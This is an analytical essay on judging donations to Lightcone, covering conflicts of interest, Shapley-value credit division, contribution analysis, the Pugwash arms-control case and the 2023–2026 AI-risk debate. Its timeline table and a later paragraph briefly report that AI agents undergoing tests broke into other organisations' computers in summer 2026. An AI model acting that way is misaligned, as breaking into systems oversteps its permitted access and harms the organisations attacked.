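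Outside recommendations for Lightcone have similar conflicts of interest. One reviewer, who called Lightcone his clear first choice, disclosed that he sat on the board of CFAR, Lightcone's former parent organisation, and had known everyone involved for a long time. Several donors gave mainly because they had benefited from LessWrong. One of them, who gave $3,000, asked readers to take the donation only as a sign that Lightcone was "a pretty good donation opportunity". Habryka's collection of outside opinions also includes Mikhail Samin's recommendation against donating.

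More evaluators help only if they make different mistakes. If the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is ρ, then averaging the opinions of n evaluators is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Twelve evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.8 independent evaluators, and even a thousand would give only about as much as two. Nobody has measured the correlation in this field, but people who read the same forum, attend the same conferences and discuss their ratings before submitting them probably share many mistakes.

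Donors who copy each other add money but no new judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes further recommendations, beyond what Tallinn is funding, so that other donors can follow them. This lets more donors benefit from the recommenders' work, but it also means that a charity with five donors may have been evaluated only once. Lightcone's appeal names well-informed people who have donated to Lightcone or recommended it, and some readers will presumably donate because of those names. If next year's appeal adds some of those readers to the list, their names won't make it stronger evidence.

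### When a funder leaves

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided most of the money for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy stopped funding Lightcone when Good Ventures decided to leave the broad area that Lightcone works in. According to Rose, this decision meant that Open Philanthropy never concluded whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give. If so, the end of the funding does not show that the largest funder had examined Lightcone and judged it unfavourably.

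How much a donor should learn from a funder's exit depends on whether the funder would have left a good organisation too. A donor who thinks there is a 50% chance that an organisation is excellent should keep that estimate if the funder would have left either way. If the funder was twice as likely to leave a weak organisation as an excellent one, she should lower it to 33%. A foundation that drops a whole area for reasons largely unrelated to results is much closer to the first case.

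Habryka attributes the loss of several funders to political and reputational constraints. He says Coefficient Giving seems to have "some kind of blacklist" that prevents it from recommending grants to Lightcone. He also expects no more money from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gave a grant in 2025, because he thinks its new leaders will worry more about their reputation. He has an obvious reason to prefer these explanations to the possibility that funders have a low opinion of his work. A funder's concern about reputation can also be justified, if being associated with an organisation would make the funder's other grants less effective.

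A funder can also give less for reasons unrelated to merit. Tallinn and another backer advanced Lightcone $1.7 million of future donations towards its settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate. Until the advance is paid off, Tallinn expects to give Lightcone only half of what the S-process recommends, so the fund's matching rate is 12.5% instead of the 25% Lightcone applied for.

A funder's exit can also make a private donation more valuable, since the donor no longer has to worry that a foundation would have filled the gap anyway. But the donor also loses the foundation's staff as a check on the organisation, and has to rely more on what the organisation says about itself.

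In his 2025 appeal, Habryka claims that all the institutions that used to fund Lightcone still consider it highly cost-effective. As support, he cites the staff who evaluated Lightcone at Open Philanthropy, and quotes Rose. Even if the claim is true, it leaves out the institutions that never funded Lightcone, some of which may have considered funding it and decided against it.

Rose himself made a narrower claim, that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum have been "strongly positive" for AI safety and will probably remain so at least into the medium term. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects, such as Lighthaven, and wasn't sure what Open Philanthropy would have decided if it had still had the choice. He also guessed that the returns to extra money diminish more steeply at LessWrong than elsewhere. So he supports Habryka on LessWrong's past value, but much less on the value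 of another donation to Lightcone as a whole.

Rose is still one of the better sources on Lightcone. He knew it well from working on its grants, but he said he felt no personal debt to it or to LessWrong. Many others who recommend Lightcone say they do feel such a debt.

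## How to divide credit among many contributors

People who owe Lightcone nothing still have to decide how much credit it deserves for a shared result. In October 2025 Simon Bazelon, Lauren Harper Pope and Liam Kerr published *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the US Democratic Party should change, and Lightcone built the website for it in a week. Habryka guessed that the site had raised the report's impact by 60% to 70%, and that Lightcone "naively" deserved about 35% of the credit. (He has published similar guesses for AI 2027 and for a book on AI risk.) Although nobody can check the 60% to 70% estimate, anyone can check whether 35% follows from it under a given rule for dividing credit.

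### Why the claims don't add up

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, collected cases where several contributors' counterfactual impacts don't add up to the total.

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though together they produced calculus.

When several contributors are all necessary, the credit they claim can add up to more than their total impact. Suppose Victoria hears about effective charities from Giving What We Can, and gives $1 million to animal charities that she finds through Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates them. If any one of the three had been missing, those charities wouldn't have got the money. Each can truthfully claim credit for the full $1 million, so the claims add up to $3 million.

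Several contributors each claiming full credit for the same outcome is only a problem if someone adds up the claims. A passer-by who pulls a drowning child out of a pond, calls an ambulance and performs CPR may have done three things that each saved the child's life, but adding them up would give three lives saved when she saved one.

### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule whose shares always add up to the total. Imagine the contributors joining a project one at a time, in every possible order. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what they add at the moment they join:

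Shapley value of i = sum, over every group S without i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of contributors, s is the number of contributors in S, and v(S) is the value that S would produce without anyone else. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which the members of S, and no one else, join before i. The second bracket is the value that i adds by joining S.

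For *Deciding to Win*, let the report be worth 1 without Lightcone's website and 1.65 with it, and let the website be worth nothing without the report. There are only two orders:

| | The authors add | Lightcone adds |
|---|---|---|
| Authors join first | 1 | 0.65 |
| Lightcone joins first | 1.65 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.325 | 0.325 |
| Shapley share of the 1.65 | 80% | 20% |
| Counterfactual share of the 1.65 | 100% | 39% |

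Habryka's 35% is close to Lightcone's counterfactual share. That figure is fine as long as nobody assumes the authors' share is the remaining 65%, since they can claim 100% on the same basis. For Lightcone to have a Shapley share of 35%, the website would have had to more than triple the report's impact. Even if the report had been worthless without the site, Lightcone's Shapley share would be only 50%.

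Now add a funder without whose money there would have been no report. Lightcone adds something only if it joins after both the authors and the funder, which happens in two of the six possible orders. Its Shapley value falls to 0.65 ÷ 3, or about 0.22. In general, if the report needs k parties, Lightcone's value is 0.65 ÷ (k + 1):

| Who the report couldn't exist without | Share of each | Lightcone's share |
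|---|---|---|
| The authors, counted as one party | 80% | 20% |
| The authors and a funder | 43% | 13% |
| Three authors, counted separately, and a funder | 23% | 8% |

Lightcone's website is equally useful in every row, and its counterfactual share stays at 39%. Its Shapley share falls by more than half because of how the evaluator counts the other parties, and there is no obviously right way to count them.

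Sempere noticed the same thing in an invented example where a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, each vaccination credited to the charity costs $0.40. If it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the cost rises to $2.20. The charity looks cheaper than the government either way, but a donor comparing it with another charity at $1 per vaccination would choose the reminder charity in the first case and the other charity in the second.

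### The argument for dividing credit

Sempere's argument for the Shapley value starts from some conditions that a fair division should meet. The shares should add up to the total, and contributors who are interchangeable should get equal shares. Someone who adds nothing to any group should get nothing. And if a project consists of two separate parts, a contributor's share of the whole should be the sum of their shares of the parts. Only the Shapley value meets all four. (Sempere says that the condition about people who add nothing follows from the other three, but splitting everything equally would meet those three as well.)

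He also wanted a rule that donors can't exploit by waiting. If a project needs $2,000 and Bob has already given half, Alice can give the other half and tell herself that she alone made the project happen. Under the Shapley value, their credit doesn't depend on who gave first.

The more practical argument is that counting full counterfactual impact can lead to worse choices. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs both gifts and does 15 units of good. Projects Q and R need one gift each and do 10 units. The total good is:

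| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to Q | 10 | 20 |

If both give to P, each can claim 15 units. If they fund Q and R instead, each can claim only 10, although the total benefit is 20 units rather than 15. With Shapley values, each would get 7.5 units for P and 10 for a separate project, so both would choose the separate projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases, but many readers have disputed this.

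### What one donation changes

The usual reply is that a donor choosing what to fund should ask only what her donation changes. In the table, what Alice's donation changes depends on where Bob gives. If he gives to P, she does best to give to P too, and if he gives to R, she does best to fund Q. Two donors who reason like this could end up at either 15 or 20.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discussed coordination problems like this, in which each person does the best they can given what the other does, but the result is only second-best. He thought each should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting differently, and whether they could persuade the others. So Alice should call Bob, and they can settle on Q and R without dividing any credit.

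Dividing credit can also make things worse. If Bob has already given to P and can't take his money back, Alice would still get credit for only 7.5 units if she funds P, but for 10 if she funds Q. She would fund Q, and the world would get 10 units instead of 15.

In Parfit's Second Rescue Mission, retold in Philosophy Now, a hundred people will die unless you and three others all join a rescue, but you could instead save 50 people elsewhere by yourself. If you count only your equal share of the rescue, which is 25 lives, you should leave, and the hundred die. But if the other three could also save 50 people each elsewhere, all four of you should go, because together you would save 200.

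The Shapley value treats two opposite situations alike:

| Two contributors produce something worth 1 | Lost if one withdraws | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both were necessary | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either would have been enough | 0 | 0.5 |

A donor thinking of withdrawing needs the middle column. The same applies when dividing credit for the researcher who did AI Safety Camp, BlueDot's course and MATS. Each programme gets a third of the credit whether all three were necessary or any one of them would have been enough. But if one programme closed, the field would lose the researcher in the first case and not in the second.

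Sempere's hiring example has the same consequence for training programmes. If a job is worth 100 units and has n equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle, the organisation that created the job gets n ÷ (n + 1) of the credit and the applicants share the rest. With seven applicants, the organisation gets 87.5 units and each applicant about 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the figures for six.) A donor who pays to train the seventh applicant gets a small share of the credit, even though the training leads to no additional work.

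Defenders of the Shapley value answer that these examples misuse it. If Bob can't change his mind, he is part of the background, and Alice is the only contributor. With one contributor, the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact, so she should complete P. I think this answer is right, but it removes most of the disagreement, because one first has to work out whose decisions are still open. That is also the hard part of estimating a counterfactual. It is especially hard with large foundations, which may have settled this year's grants but will look at what everyone else did before deciding on next year's.

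Some people distrust counterfactual impact because it seems to let donors take credit for other people's work. The philosopher Leif Wenar criticised effective altruists for overlooking people such as the mother who chooses to use a bednet. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* replies that a person choosing between two actions should compare what happens under each. Both can be right, because Wenar's point is about who deserves praise, and a donor can choose well without deciding who deserves it.

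It is also a mistake to think that one donor among hundreds makes no difference. Parfit considered a voter with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Because the result affects 200 million people, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gives up by voting.

Small donations to Lightcone work in a similar way. Suppose other people's gifts could total anything from $1 million to $1.8 million, with each amount equally likely, and Lightcone closes if it gets less than $1.4 million. A gift of $1,000 has a 1 in 800 chance of keeping it open, so the gift's expected value is 1/800 of the value of Lightcone's survival. Dividing this by the number of donors would discount the gift twice for the same reason.

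### Donors who each expect the other to pay

Two donors have $1 million each. A forum will close unless it gets $1 million, and keeping it open does 10 units of good. Each donor also has a favourite project, where $1 million would do 6 units of good and $500,000 would do 3.

| What the donors do | Total good |
|---|---|
| One saves the forum, the other funds a favourite | 16 |
| Both fund their favourites, each expecting the other to save the forum | 12 |
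| Both offer the forum the full amount, and half the money is wasted | 10 |
| Each pays half of what the forum needs and gives the rest to a favourite | 16 |

A donor who asks only what her gift changes will fund the forum if she expects the other donor not to, and hold back otherwise. This is a game of chicken, and if each expects the other to pay, the forum closes. Dividing credit doesn't help here, because half the credit for the forum is 5 units, less than the 6 each donor would get from funding her favourite, so both would fund their favourites.

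Splitting the cost between the two donors helps. If each knows that the other will pay half and no more, the forum survives only if she pays her own half, so neither has a reason to back out. Both have to be firm about this limit, because if one would cover the whole amount, the other can withdraw without the forum closing.

GiveWell faced a harder version of this problem in 2014, when a donor who planned to give a charity $1 million disagreed with GiveWell about the most money the charity should have. If GiveWell cut its own support by $1 million, the charity would gain nothing, but if it ignored the gift, the charity might end up with more than GiveWell thought it could use well. In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) thought that GiveWell's solution might have been too harsh on the donor. He also outlined an impossibility theorem, which implies that every rule for dividing value is unsatisfactory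 in some way. For example, no rule can always give each contributor exactly what would be lost without them and also make the shares add up to the total, as the case of Newton and Leibniz shows.

Sempere's calculations for larger groups of funders suggest that a funder's share of the credit depends heavily on the other donors. In one model, Open Philanthropy can fund 250 of 500 projects and ten smaller foundations can fund 20 each. Open Philanthropy pays for more than half of the funded projects but gets only about 8% of the credit, mainly because the others would have funded the best ones anyway. If it were the only funder, it would get 50%.

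### Organisations that each count the full result

Suppose three organisations spend $400,000 each and together move $1 million from a useless charity to an excellent one, and all three are necessary. Each can report that it moved $2.50 for every dollar it spent, but together they spent $1.2 million to move $1 million. Their donors would have done better to give the $1.2 million directly to the excellent charity.

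With credit divided equally, each organisation moved only about $0.83 per dollar, which correctly shows that the three together lose money. But a donor can learn this without Shapley values by asking what would happen if all three closed. And if the other two will carry on regardless, the third is still an excellent buy, because it moves $2.50 per dollar. So a large funder that supports a whole chain of organisations should evaluate them together, while a small donor can take the rest of the chain as given.

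Switching to divided credit would also put an organisation at a disadvantage if others didn't switch. Sempere pointed out that if saving a life takes four necessary parties, an organisation that counts a quarter of each life will look four times as expensive as one that counts the whole. An applicant that claimed 20% of *Deciding to Win* would look worse than one that claimed 39%, even though both figures come from the same guess. Donors could avoid this by asking every applicant how much would have been lost without it and how much everyone involved spent in total.

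### Contribution analysis

Professional evaluators often have to report on programmes with many contributors and no comparison group. One common method is contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne introduced in 1999 and set out in a 2001 journal article, *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis*. The evaluator starts with a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the programme is supposed to work, and gathers evidence for each step. She then writes up the case that the programme contributed and collects more evidence on the weakest points in that case.

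Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, reviewed 53 publications on the method. They list five conditions that Mayne set in 2011 for concluding that a programme contributed:

1. The theory of change is plausible.
2. The staff carried out the programme as planned.
3. Evidence confirms the key steps.
4. The evaluator has accounted for other influences.
5. The evaluator has ruled out rival explanations.

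Mayne later thought of a programme as one part of a "causal package". If a dropped match burns down a house, the match is part of the cause, even though the fire also needed dry wood and oxygen, and even if faulty wiring could have started it instead. Similarly, a website can be part of the reason a report had influence, even if the website would have achieved nothing without the report, and even if a television appearance could have had the same effect.

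An evaluator of *Deciding to Win* could fairly easily confirm that the website went up on time and the report got wide press coverage. She would then have to find out whether the report led any candidates to change their positions, since they might have done so anyway after reading the polls.

Mayne and Barbara Befani proposed using probabilities for this kind of investigation. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the report influenced a certain campaign. She looks for an internal memo that quotes the report, and thinks she has an 80% chance of finding one if the report did influence the campaign and a 10% chance if it didn't. Finding the memo raises her estimate to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. Failing to find one lowers it to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.45), or 18%. The 89% is her confidence that the report contributed something, not the share of the credit it deserves, though an organisation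 could easily quote it that way.

This seems to me a better test of a claim of influence than asking the claimant for a percentage, because specific evidence can prove the claim wrong. If the campaign had settled its positions a month before the report came out, the claim fails. But a donor also needs to know how much the programme contributed, and she mostly can't learn that from this method. Mayne thought evaluators should often rephrase that question, although he recognised that the people paying for evaluations would keep asking it. He later worked with others on scores for the relative importance of different causes.

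Too many groups can also be judged to have "contributed". If ten groups lobbied for the same law, all ten may meet that standard, including some that the campaign could have done without. Newton and Leibniz would likewise both count as contributors to calculus, though each developed it independently.

Nielsen and Lemire also found practical problems. The method takes so much work that two experienced users said they couldn't promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. It still has no agreed quality standards, and another evaluator has suggested that some studies use the name without following the method. A donor who receives a "contribution analysis" should therefore check whether it includes any rival explanations and a description of what would have disproved the claim.

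### Judging the advocates

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that funders of advocacy should mostly evaluate organisations rather than individual campaigns. Their main example was two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions. Both spent more than a decade building coalitions, winning over businesses and reaching the public. In 2010 Congress passed health care reform, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck.

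They also doubted that funders can learn much from which tactics worked, because opponents adapt. Phone calls to Congress were once a good way to show public support but became nearly useless once everyone organised them. Even a victory may not last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 looked like a triumph when it passed but gradually unravelled.

So they wanted funders to support many different groups, accept that most grants will fail, and judge them all together over a long period. Funders should assess each organisation's "strategic capacity", meaning how well it notices changes, adapts and uses unexpected opportunities. They should also count what an organisation does for others. For example, one that keeps losing its young staff to more prominent groups may be doing its job well if part of that job is to train them.

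This suits infrastructure better than counting successes would. Lightcone built the *Deciding to Win* site at very short notice, with about three all-nighters. That is some evidence that Lightcone can use unexpected opportunities, even if the report never changes an election.

A simple calculation supports Teles and Schmitt's point that a few results can show little. Suppose a good organisation wins one campaign in ten and a mediocre one wins one in twenty. After ten campaigns, the good one has a 65% chance of at least one win and the mediocre one a 40% chance, so a single win does little to distinguish them. By the formula for the size of a trial, detecting the difference reliably would take about 430 campaigns by each organisation. Judging a whole portfolio helps only somewhat. A funder with 50 grants would expect five wins from good organisations, but mediocre ones would still produce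 five or more about one time in ten.

If results can't separate good organisations from mediocre ones, they also can't show whether a grantmaker judges quality well. Teles and Schmitt think evaluation is a craft that depends on experience and trust, and compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who knows which informants to believe. But analysts sometimes find out that they were wrong, whereas a grantmaker can misjudge strategic capacity for a whole career without clear feedback.

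Teles and Schmitt also recommend finding out which organisations their peers listen to. They warn that competitors may be too harsh, friends may be too generous, and everyone may exaggerate their own importance. The warning about friends applies to many of the outside recommendations for Lightcone.

An advocacy evaluator replied in the same magazine that evaluators have options besides randomised trials and personal judgement. They can help clients write down how they expect change to happen, then later check which assumptions were wrong. Funders could do the same with their opinions of organisations. A grantmaker who thinks Lightcone is unusually good at spotting opportunities could write down what she expects it to do in the next two years and what would change her mind. Her predictions wouldn't measure any effect on existential risk, but after a few dozen grants she would have some idea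 of how far to trust her judgement.

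## Case histories of nuclear arms control and the AI-risk debate

Claims about who influenced a decision are easier to check once some archives are open and the participants have talked. The best-studied case that resembles today's conferences on AI risk is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Participants meet in private and speak as individuals, not for their governments, according to the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Diplomats call such unofficial talks "Track II" diplomacy. Pugwash and its long-serving leader, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

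Historians associate Pugwash mainly with two treaties, the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The 1972 treaty has been studied most closely. It limited each country's defences against incoming nuclear missiles to two sites, and later to one.

Missile defences can be worth limiting even though they are defensive. If one country builds them, its rival can respond by building enough extra warheads to overwhelm them. Defences also work best against an enemy that has already been hit and can only retaliate weakly, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first.

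### From a conference to a treaty

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argued that American scientists convinced Soviet scientists of this reasoning, and that the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study written for people who fund work on catastrophic risks, goes through his evidence one step at a time:

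| Step | Evidence | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists turn against missile defence | They argued against it in their meetings with Soviet scientists | They reached this view independently of the conferences |
| Soviet scientists come to agree | The head of the Soviet delegation was sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year | Some Soviet citizens who never attended came to the same view by reading and thinking |
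| Soviet scientists tell their leaders | They had the right contacts, and the government followed the discussions | The leaders also heard the argument from American officials |
| The leaders accept limits because of it | The government used the argument in public and in private | The leaders wanted an agreement with the United States and may have doubted that the defences would work |

The evidence is best for the second step. Two American scientists had met the head of the Soviet delegation before and after he changed his mind, and they credited the informal meetings in between with the change. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989) also describes conversations in 1964 in which American scientists warned that missile defences would speed up the arms race and proposed a treaty to limit them.

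The third step is much less certain, because very little evidence survives of scientists appealing directly to Soviet leaders. The leaders did notice when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference. One of the Soviet participants was a KGB agent and could have reported what he heard.

As for the last step, the Soviet government may have repeated the Americans' argument only to show that it was willing to negotiate. The case study treats two possibilities as about equally likely. In one, the leaders' technical advisers had already given up on missile defence, so the leaders sacrificed little by signing the treaty and would have signed it without the scientists' warnings. In the other, some advisers were still optimistic about missile defence, and the warnings were crucial.

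A commenter couldn't see how this fitted with the author's conclusion that Pugwash was a "big win". If the scientists' advice had an even chance of making the difference once it reached the leaders, Pugwash deserves credit for at most half of the treaty's value. If there was also only a 70% chance that the advice reached them, the maximum falls to 35%. That would still be a remarkable achievement for a series of conferences, even though they probably made no difference to the treaty.

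The treaty may have mattered less than its fame suggests. The author thought missile defence had turned out to be "a bit of a side issue" in slowing the arms race. The limits on offensive missiles that the two governments also agreed in 1972 were probably more important, and the author doubted that Pugwash had much influence on those.

### Disagreements about the credit

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the treaty to a group of American experts whose ideas the US government adopted as its basis for negotiating with the Soviets. This is compatible with Evangelista's account, since the same ideas could have reached Moscow through both official negotiations and unofficial contacts. But a donor in 1960 should have paid American strategists to develop their theories if the official route was the important one, and paid for travel to meetings with the Soviets if the unofficial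 one was.

In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) gave Pugwash much of the credit for the change in Soviet policy, but thought the conferences were too large to achieve it alone. Much of the work happened in a smaller study group of American and Soviet experts, which the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led on the American side. The group was first suggested at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Pugwash can therefore claim some credit for the study group, as MATS can for Apollo Research, but in both cases it is unclear whether the founders would have got together anyway.

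Many observers, however, think that the activists' influence was negligible and that the Reagan administration deserves all the credit for ending the Cold War, as the publisher of *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges. A reviewer of the book in *Physics Today* found Evangelista's argument powerful, but warned that anyone who credits scientists with changing Soviet policy risks being accused of revisionism. Some critics have treated the scientists as unwitting tools of Soviet foreign policy. A government's signature also doesn't prove that anyone persuaded it to cooperate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that states often use arms-control talks to gain an advantage over their rivals.

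These disagreements are hard to settle. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that many of the relevant documents are still classified, and that an informal channel is hard to assess in any case. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, and may also have influenced policy directly.

Much of the surviving evidence also comes from people with a reason to think well of Pugwash. In Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*, Lodovica Clavarino observes that Rotblat himself wrote many of the works on Pugwash. The scientists' official history reduced the role of their first patron, the businessman Cyrus Eaton, to money and logistics. One of the most valuable documents Evangelista found in several Moscow archives was a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet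 Pugwash group, who was trying to justify further government support. Mikhail Gorbachev later told Rotblat himself that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in forming his views on nuclear weapons.

### What the conferences cost

Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarised a review of the historical literature that Open Philanthropy had paid for. He was struck by how little money was involved. In 1963 the American branch of Pugwash estimated that it needed $50,000 a year, or about $410,000 in 2019 dollars, and in most years it got by on about half that. Eaton paid for the first conference, which met in the Canadian village of Pugwash because he had a lodge there. When the scientists later broke with him, partly because he liked publicity too much, they struggled to replace his money.

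At the full $50,000 a year, the American branch would have cost about $6 million in 2019 money over fifteen years. This leaves out the Soviet side, the London office and the travel costs that other national groups paid, so the whole enterprise cost considerably more. Even at several times the price, any donor would find it hard to match a 35% share of a treaty between superpowers.

Karnofsky was cautious about expecting similar bargains now. Philanthropists give far more than they did in the 1960s, and he doubted that leading scientists whose meetings were so influential would now struggle to raise $500,000 a year. If Lightcone is as influential as it believes, its appeals suggest that an influential organisation can still run short of money.

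Pugwash is also the most famous example of Track II diplomacy, and researchers chose to study it partly for that reason. A doctoral student working on arms control raised this as an objection to the case study, and its author replied that the aim was to find out how large a success could be, since a few big wins may account for most of the value of such programmes. This is reasonable, but a donor also needs to know how many failures to expect. If each series of dialogues cost $6 million, and one in 50 did as well as Pugwash while the rest achieved nothing, each success would cost $300 million.

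There is little research to supply the missing number. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, says the impact of foundations' money on nuclear policy is poorly documented and understudied.

### The AI-risk debate from 2023 to 2026

For the debate about AI there are no open archives yet, but most of the participants can still be asked what changed their minds. These are some of the main events and the other causes that might explain the changes in opinion or policy around them:

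| Date | Event | Other possible causes of a change at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March and May 2023 | One open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and another compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, and warnings from famous AI researchers |
| April 2025 | The AI Futures team publishes AI 2027 | Better AI models, and the companies' own predictions |
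| September 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | AI 2027 and the publicity it received |
| Summer 2026 | AI agents undergoing tests break into other organisations' computers | Earlier warnings may have affected how people understood these incidents |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and the White House and several companies sign a voluntary safety accord | The summer's incidents, politics, and the companies' commercial interests |

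The order of events rules out some claims about influence. For example, AI 2027 can't have caused the open letters of 2023, which came before it. Timing can also suggest that the influence ran in the opposite direction. LessWrong's traffic jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a major news story, so the wider debate caused part of the forum's prominence that year.

The events of September 2026 are much harder to explain. Lightcone's supporters could argue that AI 2027 and the book had prepared people to take the accord's subject seriously. A sceptic could answer that AI agents had just broken into real companies, which would worry even an official who had never read about AI risk. Both could be right if people who had read the warnings reacted faster to the break-ins or asked for more in response.

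National polls can't separate these explanations when the causes arrive close together. Suppose the share of people who are very worried about AI rises from 30% in May to 40% in October. The incidents could have caused all of that rise, the essays and books could have caused all of it, or both could have contributed. A poll in late June that already showed 37% would help, because incidents in July can't have caused the first seven points. Interviewing the same people each time would help more, since pollsters could then compare those who had read AI 2027 by June with similar people who hadn't.

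The opinions of a few dozen officials matter more for policy than average national opinion. The most convincing evidence about Pugwash came from people who had spoken to one influential man before and after he changed his mind. Someone who had interviewed officials and their advisers in the spring of 2026, and again that autumn, would have the same sort of evidence about AI.

### How AI 2027 reached its readers

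Many people besides Lightcone's staff contributed to the success of AI 2027. Kokotajlo's team supplied the forecasts, and Scott Alexander already had a large audience for his blog. Lightcone received about $100,000 for the website, less than the cost of its staff's time. Journalists wrote hundreds of news stories in more than a dozen languages, and the two most popular videos about AI 2027 had about nine million and four million views.

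Habryka's best guess is that around 100 million people read or watched something about AI 2027 through articles, videos and social media. About five million visited the site. If both figures are roughly right, only about one in 20 of the people it reached saw Lightcone's design.

80,000 Hours made a video about AI 2027, and Habryka says the video accounted for a large portion of the audience hours in the charity's latest report. An evaluator who added up the claims of 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures team and Lightcone could count one person's half-hour of viewing three times, just as adding up the claims of training programmes that share alumni could count the same person more than once.

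### Testing the 30% and the 7%

Habryka gives Lightcone about 30% of the credit for AI 2027, whereas the AI Futures team's own estimate is nearer 15%. He puts Lightcone's share of the credit for the book at about 7%, for its work on the website and the marketing. He doesn't say exactly what these percentages measure. The simplest way to test them is to read each one as the share of the impact that would have been lost without Lightcone. If that share is c, then Lightcone's work raised the impact by:

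c ÷ (1 − c)

| Claim | Share of the credit | Implied increase in impact |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, according to Habryka | 30% | 43% |
| AI 2027, according to the AI Futures team | 15% | 18% |
| The book, according to Habryka | 7% | 8% |

Part of Habryka's evidence for the first row is that many other teams have since asked Lightcone for similar websites. This shows that people admire the design, but the teams asked after AI 2027 had become famous. They might have approached whoever built its website, even if readers had come for the story rather than the design.

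Few of the people AI 2027 reached saw the site, so an increase of 43% would probably require the design to have impressed the journalists and film-makers who spread the story. That is plausible, and someone could ask them. The makers of the two most popular videos must remember roughly how they found AI 2027, and whether they would have bothered with it as a plain document. Their answers wouldn't be perfectly reliable, but their videos account for 13 million views, and talking to both of them would take only an afternoon.

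An evaluator could also test the design's effect on people who did visit the site by recruiting readers and randomly showing them either Lightcone's version or the same text on a plain page. If 30% finished Lightcone's version and 21% finished the plain one, the design would have raised readership by 43%. Detecting that difference would take about 360 people per group, by the usual formula, and detecting an 18% increase would take about 1,500 per group. Either test is affordable for a project that cost $750,000, and the result would be useful to anyone thinking of paying Lightcone for another website.

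No comparable test could confirm the 8% figure for the book, because sales of books on the same subject differ by far more than 8% and nobody can publish the same book twice. Habryka also says that Lightcone's branding contributed to the book's place on the *New York Times* bestseller list. An 8% increase in sales could have put the book on the list only if it would otherwise have narrowly missed it. The website may have been more useful afterwards, because people can read its answers to common questions about AI risk without buying the book.

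Habryka says the work on the book was partly a result of AI 2027. If so, some of the credit for Lightcone's contribution to the book belongs to the people who wrote AI 2027, and a donor who counts the two projects as separate successes would overestimate how often Lightcone succeeds.

### What influential readers have said

The US vice-president has read AI 2027. One reader of Habryka's 2025 appeal thought the value of this should be based on what political campaigners would pay for it, since vice-presidents have historically had about an even chance of becoming president. Campaigners would pay a lot, but they pay for access in the hope of changing a decision, and nobody has yet pointed to a decision that changed. An official may also read about a risk because he is already worried about it.

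In his 2024 appeal, Habryka collected other signs that important people read LessWrong or writing that it has influenced. They don't all support the same conclusion:

| Who | What they said or did | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety | In China, he was struck that officials and researchers listed nearly the same AI risks as a LessWrong or EA Forum post | The ideas are widespread, but their route is unknown |
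| Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe | He suggested that the writer Gwern might have had the best record of predicting AI since about 2019 | One of the forum's writers was right early |
| Dominic Cummings, formerly chief adviser to the British prime minister | He has talked about the effect of a LessWrong post on the government's response to Covid | A particular post affected a particular government |

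Clifford himself said he didn't know how much of the resemblance was causal. He also said there had been many Track II talks about AI safety, so the ideas may have reached Beijing through something like Pugwash. Some of the shared vocabulary is older than any of these groups. Defence ministries were using "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), one of his examples, before LessWrong existed. And as with the Soviet negotiators, people may use their visitors' terms out of politeness.

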